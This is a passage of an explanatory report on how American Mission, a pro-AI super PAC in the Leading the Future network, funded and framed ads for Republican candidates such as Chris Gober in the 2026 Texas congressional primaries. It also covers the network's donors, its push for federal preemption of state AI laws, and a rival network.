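# American Mission's ads in the 2026 Texas Republican primaries for Congress

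## Who was behind the ads?

American Mission belongs to Leading the Future, a political spending network whose backers include AI investors and the president of OpenAI, The Texas Tribune reported. Before the Texas primary of 3 March 2026, American Mission paid for an ad supporting Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer running for the US House of Representatives in the state's 10th Congressional District. The ad promoted Gober as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI.

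### Super PACs and Texas primaries

American Mission is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but cannot give them money or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains. It can buy its own ads, and this spending is legally called an independent expenditure. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) defines the term as a payment for a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of a named federal candidate and that the payer has not coordinated with any campaign or party. The watchdog group filed the complaint in May 2026 over how American Mission reported its payments.

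The complaint went to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes campaign finance reports and enforces the law on them. A committee that reports an independent expenditure to the FEC must certify, under penalty of perjury, that it did not act "in cooperation, consultation, or concert with" the candidate. America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a filing by another super PAC, includes this standard wording. Gober's campaign therefore could not lawfully have helped to write the ad. The ad's text is evidence of what American Mission thought would win votes in the district, but it is little evidence of what Gober wanted to stress.

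Super PACs also have to name their donors, but a donor can be another committee. American Mission's reports listed Leading the Future as the source of nearly all its money, so voters had to check Leading the Future's own reports to find the people behind it. Both committees filed their year-end reports on 30 January 2026, about a month before the primary, so a voter willing to read both could have traced the money in time.

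Texas holds a primary for each party to choose its candidates for Congress. A candidate who wins more than half the vote becomes the nominee. If nobody does, the top two compete in a runoff, which in 2026 was held on 26 May. In a district based in Lubbock, the businessman Tom Sell won 40 percent in March, more than double the share of any opponent, but still faced a runoff. In the newly drawn 32nd District, the second-placed candidate dropped out, so Jace Yarbrough became the nominee without a runoff, according to The Texas Tribune.

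In a safe seat, one that a single party is almost certain to win in November, the primary in effect picks the member of Congress. Sell's district is solidly Republican, so the winner of its runoff would be the heavy favourite in the general election. No incumbent was running there or in the 10th District, where Gober hoped to succeed the retiring Michael McCaul. A group that cares which Republican holds a safe Republican seat has little to gain by waiting until the general election, when the choice is between a Republican and a Democrat.

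### One parent and its arms

Leading the Future, American Mission's parent organisation, registered as a super PAC on 15 August 2025, and American Mission registered five days later. The parent raises money and passes it on. Campaign Legal Center noted that, as of late April 2026, it had reported no independent expenditures of its own. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which runs to the end of 2025, lists $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democratic candidates, on 15 December. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that each received another $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, which brings the total to $10 million apiece.

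Think Big and American Mission have almost the same mission statement, except for the party's name. American Mission says on its website that its purpose is to back "Republican candidates who champion a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" that keeps the United States ahead in AI, and to oppose those who do not. In Texas, the network had spent only on Republicans through mid-March.

Supporting both parties is a disadvantage in a Republican primary. In an October 2025 article cited by Campaign Legal Center, NBC News reported that the new super PAC had irked the White House and planned to back AI-friendly candidates from both parties. A Republican-only arm with a patriotic name is better suited to sponsor an ad about loyalty to Donald Trump, whether or not the founders had that in mind when they divided the network.

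Political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. He is also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, as Fortune (2025) reported when Leading the Future launched.

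Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the method is to build a very large fund, use it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spend freely on allies and possible allies in both parties. Leading the Future also took on one of the people who had used this method at Fairshake.

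The arms are legally separate committees, but the same few people appear in their paperwork. Vlasto is the treasurer of Think Big. Britney Gonzalez signed Leading the Future's year-end report as treasurer and is also American Mission's treasurer. Treasurers often serve several committees at once, so a shared treasurer would prove little by itself. The transfers are much better evidence that this is one operation.

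The network's two remaining branches are smaller. American Mission Florida is a state committee that received $3 million from Leading the Future in early 2026 and supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, received $500,000 from Leading the Future in October 2025. It campaigns more on AI than on particular candidates. According to a *Wired* report that Campaign Legal Center cites, it has paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. Unlike the super PACs, this type of nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors, which is why critics call its funds "dark money".

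### Where the money came from

By the end of 2025, Leading the Future had taken in $50.1 million in contributions from four donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave $25 million in August. Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave $100,000. The only other income was about $210,000 in bank interest.

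Four months later, Campaign Legal Center said in its complaint that the donors had given more than $125 million: $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each from its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity.

Part of the gap between the two totals is new money. Axios reported that Leading the Future raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The rest of the gap comes from double counting. Federal rules attribute a partnership's gift both to the partnership and to the individual partners, so the 2025 report lists the firm's $25 million gift once under the firm and again as two entries of $12.5 million, for Andreessen and for Horowitz, labeled "partnership attribution". The committee's total leaves out those two entries, as it must. Including them would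 have brought contributions for 2025 to $75.1 million.

| Donor | To end of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Actual total | Campaign Legal Center's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $25.0m | $25.0m | $50.0m | $100.0m |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25.0m | none | $25.0m | $25.0m |
| Perplexity | $0.1m | none | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| Total | $50.1m | $25.0m | $75.1m | $125.1m |

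The committee's bank balance fits the lower figure. It ended 2025 with $39.3 million, then took in $25 million and sent $13 million to its affiliates. That leaves about $51 million, which is the balance Leading the Future reported. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report from July, also puts the sum raised at more than $75 million. The mistake doesn't affect the complaint, which concerns the companies that American Mission and Think Big paid, not the two groups' donors.

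The network's announcements are harder to reconcile with the filings. It launched with talk of $100 million and had raised half of that by the end of the year. In spring 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, nearly twice the total contributions to Leading the Future. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, whose donors are secret, and some may have been money promised but not yet received, but outsiders cannot check either possibility.

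Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in total, and it told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff in June that the couple had no plans to give more and that the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company. Some OpenAI employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

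The Texas ads were not OpenAI's own, as the company is not among the donors. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, a statement OpenAI published in June 2026, describes the support from its president and his wife, the Brockmans, as personal. It also denies that the company directs Leading the Future or can see into its operations. But the Brockmans gave half of the money that Leading the Future had raised by the primary season, and most of the rest came from a firm that has invested in OpenAI.

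By late April 2026, American Mission had reported $10 million from Leading the Future, nearly 98 percent of its funds, and $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, a company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, the Austin billionaire who co-founded the data analysis firm Palantir. American Mission had spent about $4.4 million in all states by then, so the first transfer from Leading the Future, of $5 million, could have covered every ad it ran in Texas before the March vote. That transfer came out of the 2025 gifts, which the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz had supplied in equal parts.

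The network named Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway among its backers at its launch. Neither appears among the donors in Leading the Future's report for 2025. Lonsdale gave directly to the Republican arm, and any gift from Conway must have come later or gone somewhere else. Lonsdale and Gober both had ties to America PAC, Elon Musk's super PAC. CNBC reported that Lonsdale gave it $1 million in 2024 through the same company, and Gober was formerly its chief lawyer. These ties do not show that Lonsdale had any say in whom American Mission supported.

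### What the network wants

Leading the Future says it wants one national set of rules for AI. Moffatt and Vlasto said in spring 2026 that they judge candidates by their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities. In its mission statement, the group promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as well as the people who support those policies. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* quotes Build American AI's call for a "uniform national approach".

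One national set of rules requires federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. A federal law that preempted it would end those requirements unless it included similar ones. Think Big argued against such state laws in an early ad attacking Alex Bores, a co-author of the act who was running for Congress. The ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Congress has fought over preemption since 2025 but has not passed it.

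Critics describe this programme differently. Campaign Legal Center says the network exists to elect candidates "who want to keep AI largely unregulated". Citation Needed, published by the researcher and tech industry critic Molly White, says American Mission is trying to prevent stricter regulation, mainly through federal rules that would override stronger state protections. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* applies the label "corporate supremacist" to committees built on the Fairshake model.

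Both sides agree that Leading the Future wants federal law to override state law. They disagree about what would follow, because the phrase "national framework" doesn't specify it. A federal law could apply New York's duties nationwide, or it could cancel them and replace them with very little. Leading the Future has not publicly committed to any particular safeguard, while its mission statement lists at some length what it will oppose. That gives the critics' reading a good deal of support, though "unregulated" goes further than anything the network has asked for.

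The main opposition with comparable money is the Public First network, which formed some months after Leading the Future to counter it. Public First Action, the nonprofit at its centre, favours stronger safeguards. Its priorities include keeping the states' authority over AI, protecting whistleblowers who expose dangerous activity at AI companies, and requiring developers of advanced AI to tell lawmakers in advance what they are doing. In February 2026, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI founded by former OpenAI staff, announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Public First Action is tied to Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, which both spent money in the Texas primaries, and to Public First PAC, which funds the other two super PACs. Anthropic has stipulated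 that its money may not go to elections, as Sledge reported, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and a few employees gave to Defending Our Values. Both networks have one arm for each party, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and both have a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

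## Which Texas candidates did American Mission back, and why them?

American Mission backed five Republicans for the US House in Texas in 2026. It supported Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann before the March primary, Jace Yarbrough around the time of the primary, and Tom Sell in the runoff. Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI, also lists spending for Representative Nathaniel Moran in the general election in its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Moran was the only incumbent among the five.

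| Candidate | District | Occupation | How the seat came open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | 10th | Political lawyer | Michael McCaul retired |
| Jessica Steinmann | 8th | Constitutional lawyer | Morgan Luttrell retired |
| Jace Yarbrough | 32nd | Constitutional lawyer | New map; the Democratic incumbent ran elsewhere |
| Tom Sell | 19th | Agricultural lobbyist and rancher | Jodey Arrington retired |
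| Nathaniel Moran | 1st | Member of Congress | Not open |

### Why so many seats were open

Most of the seats were open because of retirements. McCaul, first elected in 2004, announced on 14 September 2025 that he would not run again. Luttrell had already made the same decision, and Arrington followed in mid-November. Nationally, Ballotpedia's *Texas' 10th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Republican primary)* counts 56 House members who were not seeking re-election, including 35 Republicans. In 2024 there were 45, including 21 Republicans.

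In August 2025 Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts to win more seats, as Donald Trump had wanted. The 32nd had been a compact Dallas district that leaned Democratic by 22 points. It now runs from the Dallas suburbs deep into rural East Texas and leans Republican by 17, according to election analysts at Inside Elections, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Jace Yarbrough*. Julie Johnson, the Democrat who held the seat, ran in the 33rd instead. The redrawing hardly changed the 10th. Trump carried it by 25 points in 2024 and would have carried it by 23 under the new lines.

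Within a month of American Mission's registration, two safe Republican seats in Texas had no incumbent running. These vacancies suited a new super PAC because the winners might stay for a long time, and another chance to help choose a newcomer there might not come for ten years. In the 19th district, Arrington served ten years, his predecessor 14 and the member before that nearly two decades.

### Chris Gober

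Gober is a Harvard-trained lawyer in Austin who has spent most of his career working for Republicans. *Elon Musk PAC’s Lawyer Files for Congressional Seat in Texas* (Autullo and Killelea, 2025) describes him as a former top lawyer for the party's Senate campaign committee. In 2022 he helped Senator Ted Cruz win a Supreme Court case about how campaigns repay loans from their own candidates. His law firm, Lex Politica, represents much of the Republican campaign world.

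Gober's best-known client is Elon Musk. In 2024, as chief lawyer of Musk's America PAC, he defended its $1 million payments to swing-state voters after Philadelphia's district attorney sued the group for running an illegal lottery. Musk had called the awards random, but Gober testified that the group had picked the recipients in advance, choosing people its leaders thought would be effective spokespeople. Robert Brown, one of his primary opponents, attacked him over this testimony and called him the "$300 million man", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in February. After the primary, Gober and America PAC jointly sponsored a reception for 33 House candidates during the Republicans' midterm convention in Dallas, according to David Dayen, executive editor of the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*.

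Texas Republicans hired Gober's firm to oversee the redistricting that produced the new map. Adam Kincaid, who drew the districts, testified at the trial over the map's legality that there were "significant requests that I had to consider" from Gober, and that he had honoured as many as he could. The testimony shows that Gober had influence, but not which districts it affected or on whose behalf he made the requests. Dayen's conclusion that Gober had "significant control" over the shape of the state's districts goes further than this evidence.

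Dayen acknowledges that nobody knows how Gober affected the lines of his own district, the 10th. Gober owns a penthouse in downtown Austin just inside the district's border, and his law firm's office was due to move into the district under the new map. But it seems less likely that he drew the seat for himself, because McCaul announced his retirement only after the map had passed, the new lines made the seat slightly less Republican, and a House member need not live in the district.

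His business interests are better documented. In the Clerk of the House of Representatives' *Financial Disclosure Report* (2026), which candidates must complete, Gober valued his stakes in Maven Advocacy Partners and Maven Defense Solutions at $1 million to $5 million each. He listed himself as a member and manager of both, and described them as "strategic advisory services" firms. He also reported a stake in Lex Politica worth $25 million to $50 million, which two partners are buying from him in instalments until the end of 2027. He withheld the names of his law clients, citing confidentiality agreements and Texas's rules for lawyers.

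The form does not name Maven's clients either, but Maven Advocacy Partners is a registered federal lobbying firm, and Dayen lists several of its clients. Radiant Nuclear is developing small reactors to power data centres, and Terraflow Energy stores energy for data centres. 9 Mothers Defense and Perseus Defense build AI systems to stop drones. Kela Defense, another military technology company, was founded by the former head of Palantir's Israeli business. Maven Advocacy Partners earned $900,000 from lobbying in 2025 and 2026. Maven Defense Solutions, which also arranges deals with investors, does not disclose its clients.

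So Gober had a financial interest in the growth of data centres and military AI before he began campaigning. But none of the clients on Dayen's list develops large AI models. They need electricity, permits and defence contracts, and a state law on safety testing for chatbots would matter little to most of them.

Dayen's most serious allegation has the weakest support. He writes that Gober "appears to have helped" SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, obtain a 25-year exemption from local property tax for a semiconductor plant in Grimes County, which is in the 10th District. An unnamed source told the magazine that Gober had met a county official before the county approved the deal. Even if the meeting took place, it is not clear what the two discussed or whether Gober changed anyone's mind. The plant also cannot explain why American Mission backed him, because the project became public in May 2026,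 five months after the super PAC's first ad for him.

Dayen also reports that Joe Lonsdale, who appears to have funded American Mission through his company, donated the legal maximum to Gober's campaign. That is the most direct link between Gober and the people who paid for the ads. But the maximum is only a few thousand dollars per election. Lonsdale also lives in the part of Austin that the 10th District covers, and it is not unusual for a rich conservative to give to the leading Republican in his own district.

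Gober described his aims differently to different audiences. When he entered the race in October 2025, he said Trump "needs proven allies who know how to beat the Left". At a candidate forum in the small town of Livingston, he talked about the border, fraud and government spending. When CNN asked him about American Mission's ad in December, he put technology first. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* quotes an email in which Gober said he was running to "champion" the "world-class innovators" in his district and to help America win "the global technology race".

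Ballotpedia's *Chris Gober* copied the "Ensuring America's AI Dominance" section of Gober's campaign site on 15 January 2026. In it, he promised to protect American innovation from Chinese espionage and to support "smart investments" in AI infrastructure. He also promised that such projects would not raise rural residents' power bills or reduce their water supply. This is less friendly to the industry than one might expect from the network's first candidate in Texas. He did not say whether states should be free to regulate AI, the issue that matters most to American Mission's parent.

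The copy dates from about a month after the first ad, so it can't show what Gober had told voters about AI before the ads began. His businesses are better evidence of his earlier position, since they were already operating in 2025.

### Jessica Steinmann and Jace Yarbrough

Steinmann ran in the 8th District, a safe Republican seat north of Houston. She had directed the Justice Department's office for victims of crime in 2020 and 2021 and later brought lawsuits for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Her launch statement, printed in The Gilmer Mirror's *Jessica Hart Steinmann, America First Conservative, Donald J. Trump and Ted Cruz* (2025), described her as having worked for both Trump and Cruz. Gober helped build the same think tank, according to Dayen, and Cruz was his client. In 2025, Cruz led the Senate attempt to limit state AI laws. It is plausible that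 Steinmann and Gober share his view on this, but people who work for a senator don't necessarily support all of the senator's causes.

Steinmann did not campaign on AI at first. Ballotpedia's *Jessica Steinmann* reproduces her campaign priorities as of 20 November 2025 under eight headings, including the border, election integrity and girls' sports. The closest to the network's concerns was energy, where she wanted to end "crippling restrictions" on production. By the time The Texas Tribune looked at her site in the spring, she had added sections on AI and cryptocurrency, saying she wanted to cut regulations to secure America's AI dominance over China and to "keep crypto entrepreneurs here at home".

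Steinmann may have held these views all along and published them as her campaign developed. She may also have added the sections after noticing that AI and crypto groups were looking for candidates, or after American Mission had already chosen her. The dates do not show which explanation is correct, but they do make her website poor evidence that American Mission found a candidate who was already campaigning for its policies.

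Yarbrough, a lawyer and Air Force reservist with a degree in electrical engineering, had a more visible interest in technology. He had lost a race for the Texas Senate in 2024. His listed priorities in the race for the new 32nd District included beating China on AI investment and development. Branch, a voter guide, lists him as supporting investment in AI and blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. He also answered a crypto advocacy group's questionnaire, and Stand With Crypto's *TX Congressional District 32* rates him "very pro-crypto" based on his answers.

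Yarbrough told the Tribune after the primary that he wanted to make it easier for fossil fuel companies to get permits, partly to supply power for AI. "I see the AI race as critical for us to win," he said. His position on visas would have been less welcome to technology companies, many of which rely on them to hire foreign workers. In his answers to Ballotpedia's survey, he promised to end the abuse of visa programmes that he said replace American workers with cheap foreign labour.

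It is unclear whether American Mission spent its money in the 32nd District before or after the 3 March primary. Transformer's Texas summary lists the whole sum under the runoff, but its page for the race lists the same amount under the primary. The Tribune counts Yarbrough among the candidates American Mission helped in crowded primaries. If the spending came after 3 March, the super PAC was backing a candidate who had already finished first with just under half the vote.

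### Tom Sell and Nathaniel Moran

Sell is known in West Texas for farm policy. He worked for Representative Larry Combest, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, and in 2005 they set up a lobbying firm, Combest, Sell & Associates, according to the local news site Lubbock Lights. Arrington, the retiring member, cited Sell's experience working on a farm bill as an advantage, KTTZ (2026) reported. Sell's opponents used his career against him, and Jason Corley, a former county commissioner, called him a "career lobbyist".

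Before the primary, Sell said very little related to AI. Answering questions from Lubbock Lights, he promised to get rid of costly regulations and to promote "agriculture, energy, military, health care, transportation, housing, data" and other parts of the local economy. He may have meant data centres by "data", but he did not elaborate. American Mission had spent heavily on him by 1 April 2026, but Branch's *Tom Sell*, which summarises his campaign site as of that date, includes support for "energy dominance" and no position on AI.

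Moran, a lawyer and former county judge, has represented the 1st District in East Texas, another safe seat, since 2023. Unlike the other four, he was in Congress when it considered limits on state AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill, which included a moratorium on state and local AI regulation. Almost every House Republican voted for the bill, according to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report by the liberal advocacy group Center for American Progress Action. But a vote for a huge budget bill is weak evidence of what any member thought of one clause, and the Senate later removed the moratorium.

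### Agreement, good odds or connections?

Leading the Future says it supports people who agree with it. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Quartz that the group wanted to elect "as many pro-innovation candidates as possible". Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly described the strategy as electing "kindred spirits".

Gober's businesses and Yarbrough's platform support this explanation. Steinmann's site supports it only if she held those views before she published them, and Sell's record hardly supports it. The larger problem is that the candidates' agreement was so general. Almost every Republican in these primaries wanted less regulation, more energy and a defeat for China. Leading the Future wants federal preemption, which is more specific, and none of the four newcomers is known to have endorsed it before the spending began.

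It is also hard to tell the rival network's candidates from American Mission's by their public statements alone. The rival network's Republican arm, Defending Our Values PAC, backed Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in two other Texas districts. De La Cruz supported AI and crypto development, along with stricter export controls on chips and better security at AI laboratories. Mealer called for American dominance in AI and for "clear, uniform regulations across the country", which sounds closer to Leading the Future's programme than anything on Gober's site does.

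The ban on coordination does not stop a super PAC from privately asking candidates for their views on policy, so American Mission may have known more about Sell's opinions than voters did. If so, the first explanation could still be right, but outsiders cannot see the evidence for it.

At least two opponents took clearly different positions. Ben Bius, a property developer who finished second to Gober, complained in Ballotpedia's survey that data centres were straining the Texas electricity grid. He pointed out that the federal government had proposed to preempt Texas law, and he promised to defend the state's rights. Without naming Gober, he called him "the chosen candidate for the tech billionaires" and said those billionaires wanted to "stop the rightful control of AI". Another opponent, the software engineer Brandon Hawbaker, worried about AI taking jobs, but his remedy was to lower the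 cost of living.

In the 19th, Sell's runoff opponent was Abraham Enriquez, the founder of a conservative group that campaigns among Hispanic voters. Enriquez told the podcaster Blaise Regan, in *Abraham Enriquez*, that data centres were the issue that surprised him most on the campaign trail. He was excited about AI coming to West Texas but thought "the state should handle those conversations" and that the federal government should stay out. He also criticised super PACs that pushed AI investment against the wishes of state lawmakers. He gave the interview in May, after American Mission had begun spending for Sell, so his position may have been partly a response to that spending.

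Both men were defending local water, electricity and state authority rather than campaigning for safety rules like New York's, but this still put them at odds with a group that wants Washington to set the rules. In the 32nd, Ballotpedia's summaries of Yarbrough's three main opponents mention the national debt, taxes and Christian conservatism but not AI, and no candidate in the 8th is known to have made an issue of it. American Mission therefore had a policy reason to prefer Gober to Bius and perhaps Sell to Enriquez, but no obvious policy reason for its choices in the other two open seats.

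The candidates' chances of winning explain more of American Mission's choices. By the middle of February, Gober had the support of Trump, the Speaker of the House and the governor, and had raised over four times as much as anyone else in the race. Trump endorsed Gober in December, the same month as American Mission's first ad for him. Yarbrough had raised only about $425,000 by 11 February, while two of his opponents had each raised around $1.9 million, but Trump had endorsed him a week earlier. Moran was an incumbent in a safe seat.

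Sell's case is the most revealing because American Mission stayed out of the first round, when seven Republicans were running, Trump had not endorsed any of them, and the governor supported Enriquez. Sell finished that round far ahead of Enriquez, according to Ballotpedia's *Abraham Enriquez (R) and Tom Sell (R) are running in the May* (2026). The super PAC then started spending almost at once. This timing suggests that Sell's views on AI were not the main attraction, since they would have been just as attractive in February, when he needed the help more.

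American Mission cannot have chosen candidates on their odds alone, since there were other likely winners it could have backed. The Texas Tribune reported that Jon Bonck won the runoff for an open, heavily Republican seat in the Houston area on the same night as Sell, and Transformer lists no AI super PAC spending in Bonck's race. This pattern fits a group that looked for front-runners and then backed only some of them. Agreement on AI may well have helped decide which ones, though the public evidence suggests that, at least in Sell's case, the group did not require much of it.

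Donor connections help explain American Mission's choice mainly in Gober's case. Lonsdale supported him directly and also gave to American Mission, and both men had been involved with America PAC. Gober's work as Musk's lawyer is unlikely to have recommended him to the Brockmans, because Musk has sued OpenAI and Greg Brockman. Musk is also not among Leading the Future's reported donors. Dayen does not trace any money from the Brockmans or Andreessen Horowitz to Gober or his firms.

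The other candidates' links are even weaker. Transformer also tracks donations from employees of AI companies, and it lists none for Gober or Yarbrough and only one for Steinmann, $500 from someone at Google. This count would miss investors like Lonsdale, who do not work for the companies it covers. But if personal ties had driven the selection, one would expect more of them among the candidates who came after Gober.

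## What did the ads say, and why did they leave out AI?

Leading the Future released its first two candidate ads on Wednesday, 10 December 2025. American Mission paid for one supporting Gober, and Think Big paid for one attacking Alex Bores in New York. *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, an article in the newsletter Popular Information, gives the weekday. Gold's CNN story identifies the week by mentioning Trump's promise that Monday, 8 December, to sign an executive order overriding state AI laws.

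The network showed both ads to CNN first and called them the "opening phase" of its work in the midterms. It was open with reporters about its interest in AI. CNN's readers learned that a pro-AI group was promoting Gober, but a voter in the 10th District who saw the ad only on television did not.

### The Gober ad, claim by claim

The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission's ads called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative" and said he "knows how to win a fight". Their only reference to technology was his support for investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gold quotes slightly different words, "promoting American technology investment". Both quotes may come from one script, or American Mission may have run more than one version between December and March. A "MAGA warrior" version also ran online. Koltai found it in Google's public archive of political ads while analysing more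 than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat (*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, 2026).

The two labels about Trump were fair enough. Trump endorsed Gober the same month, and Club for Growth, which supports free-market conservatives, mentioned this when it endorsed him too. But the network was not trying to get more Trump loyalists into Congress, though a viewer who took the ad at face value would have concluded that American Mission was. Leading the Future's money also paid for Think Big's message in Utah, which, Koltai found, told voters they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate for Congress, because he "fought back against MAGA".

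The claim that Gober knew how to win a fight also had a basis. Besides his work for Cruz and Musk, he had helped the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, avoid a finding of professional misconduct over Paxton's efforts to overturn the 2020 election, according to Autullo and Killelea. Many Republican primary voters would have counted that in his favour. But none of this work involved AI, so viewers couldn't tell from this part of the ad why an AI group liked him.

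Only the ad's line about China came close to the sponsor's purpose. The network's mission statement also presents AI as a contest with China, but the ad referred to "technology investment" instead of AI. Viewers who had followed the lobbying might have recognised the argument. Two weeks earlier, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) had described the super PAC as having plenty of cash to defend AI's growth as critical to countering China. Other viewers could have taken "technology investment" in Texas to mean a chip factory, a defence contractor or a rocket plant.

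It could also have meant a data centre, which many voters would have liked much less. The vague wording let American Mission praise investment in general without defending data centres, which were causing arguments across the state over water and electricity.

More importantly, the two AI networks aren't fighting about investment. Leading the Future wants federal preemption, but the ad gave no hint that its sponsor hoped Congress would override Texas's own AI laws. The sponsor's name didn't help either, because "American Mission" could be the name of almost any conservative organisation. Election law requires a super PAC to identify itself in its ads, but not to explain what it wants.

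### Steinmann, Yarbrough and Sell

In its television ad for Jessica Steinmann, American Mission promised that she would fight to "promote and advance American innovation", back law enforcement and make life more affordable, The Texas Tribune reported. "Innovation" is the network's usual word for what it supports. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, described the goal as a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions" in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). To a voter north of Houston, innovation is simply a good thing that nobody opposes, but to people in Washington who follow AI policy, the word suggests opposition to strict rules.

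By the spring, Steinmann's website was more explicit about AI than this ad, with a section on cutting regulations to secure AI dominance. The difference is understandable because a candidate's website mostly reaches people who are already interested in her, while a television ad also reaches people who might be put off by that position.

Much less is known about what American Mission told voters about Jace Yarbrough and Tom Sell. The Texas Tribune quotes no ad for either man and describes the early spending on Sell only as "ads and texts". Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026), an online library of the industry's political ads, fills some of the gaps for other candidates. The group, which is critical of large technology companies, warns that it cannot catalogue all the digital ads, and text messages are even harder to trace. The evidence that American Mission kept AI out of its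 Texas ads is therefore strong for Gober and fairly good for Steinmann. For Yarbrough and Sell, we can only infer it, though reasonably, because the Tribune found that most ads from AI-funded super PACs did not mention the technology. But Yarbrough talked openly about winning the AI race, so a mailer could plausibly have quoted him on it.

### The ad against Alex Bores

Think Big's ad in New York was almost entirely about AI. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* reprints much of the script from *The Washington Post*. Think Big accused Bores of wanting "Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" through his state bill, the RAISE Act. It said the bill would "crush innovation", cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. It also tied him to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. Think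 Big said America needed "one smart national policy" with clear standards for safe AI instead. Institute for Family Studies' *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025) quotes another line, "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress."

A Manhattan voter could therefore learn from one ad what the sponsor wanted and why it opposed Bores, while the Gober ad, which the same network released on the same day, did not tell Texans what the sponsor wanted or why it had taken a side. A general rule against mentioning AI cannot explain why the Texas ad left it out.

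Even so, Think Big presented itself as the side that cared about safety rather than arguing for light regulation, and asked whether people linked to Bankman-Fried should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". That was a sensible way to talk to a public that wanted safety rules, but it left out a good deal. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later persuaded lawmakers to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, and Leading the Future then supported the final law. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Vlasto, the network's co-leader, cited this support as evidence that the network was not against state laws. In the ad, Think Big had objected to state rules as such. The network evidently cared about how strict the rules were as well as who wrote them, but Think Big told voters only about the second concern.

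The network was so direct in New York partly because Bores had made his name with the RAISE Act, so an attack on the bill was also an attack on his main achievement. The ad also served as a warning to other politicians, which only works if they know what they are being warned about. Vlasto told the *Post* that Bores "just happened to be first, but he's not the last". Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major aim of the super PACs on both sides was to send a message to other candidates. American Mission didn't need the Gober ad to send such a message, only to help Gober win.

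Think Big's first ad about Bores attacked him on AI, but its second, six weeks later, turned to his past job at Palantir. Bores had expected the network to avoid AI altogether. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he said in an interview for *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), "because they're in the wrong." He thought it would pick higher-profile issues, as other groups aligned with the tech industry had done with past candidates. City & State (2026) reports that Think Big spent $326,000 on the Palantir ad, compared with nearly $120,000 on the first, and that Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter accusing the group of making false statements.

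Think Big wrote the Palantir ad for Democratic primary voters in Manhattan, who were likely to object to people working at the company. The network itself can hardly have objected, since Palantir's co-founder Lonsdale was among its backers. Like the Gober ad, the Palantir ad used a message chosen to suit the voters rather than to explain the sponsor's interest, though this time the message was negative.

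### Public distrust of AI

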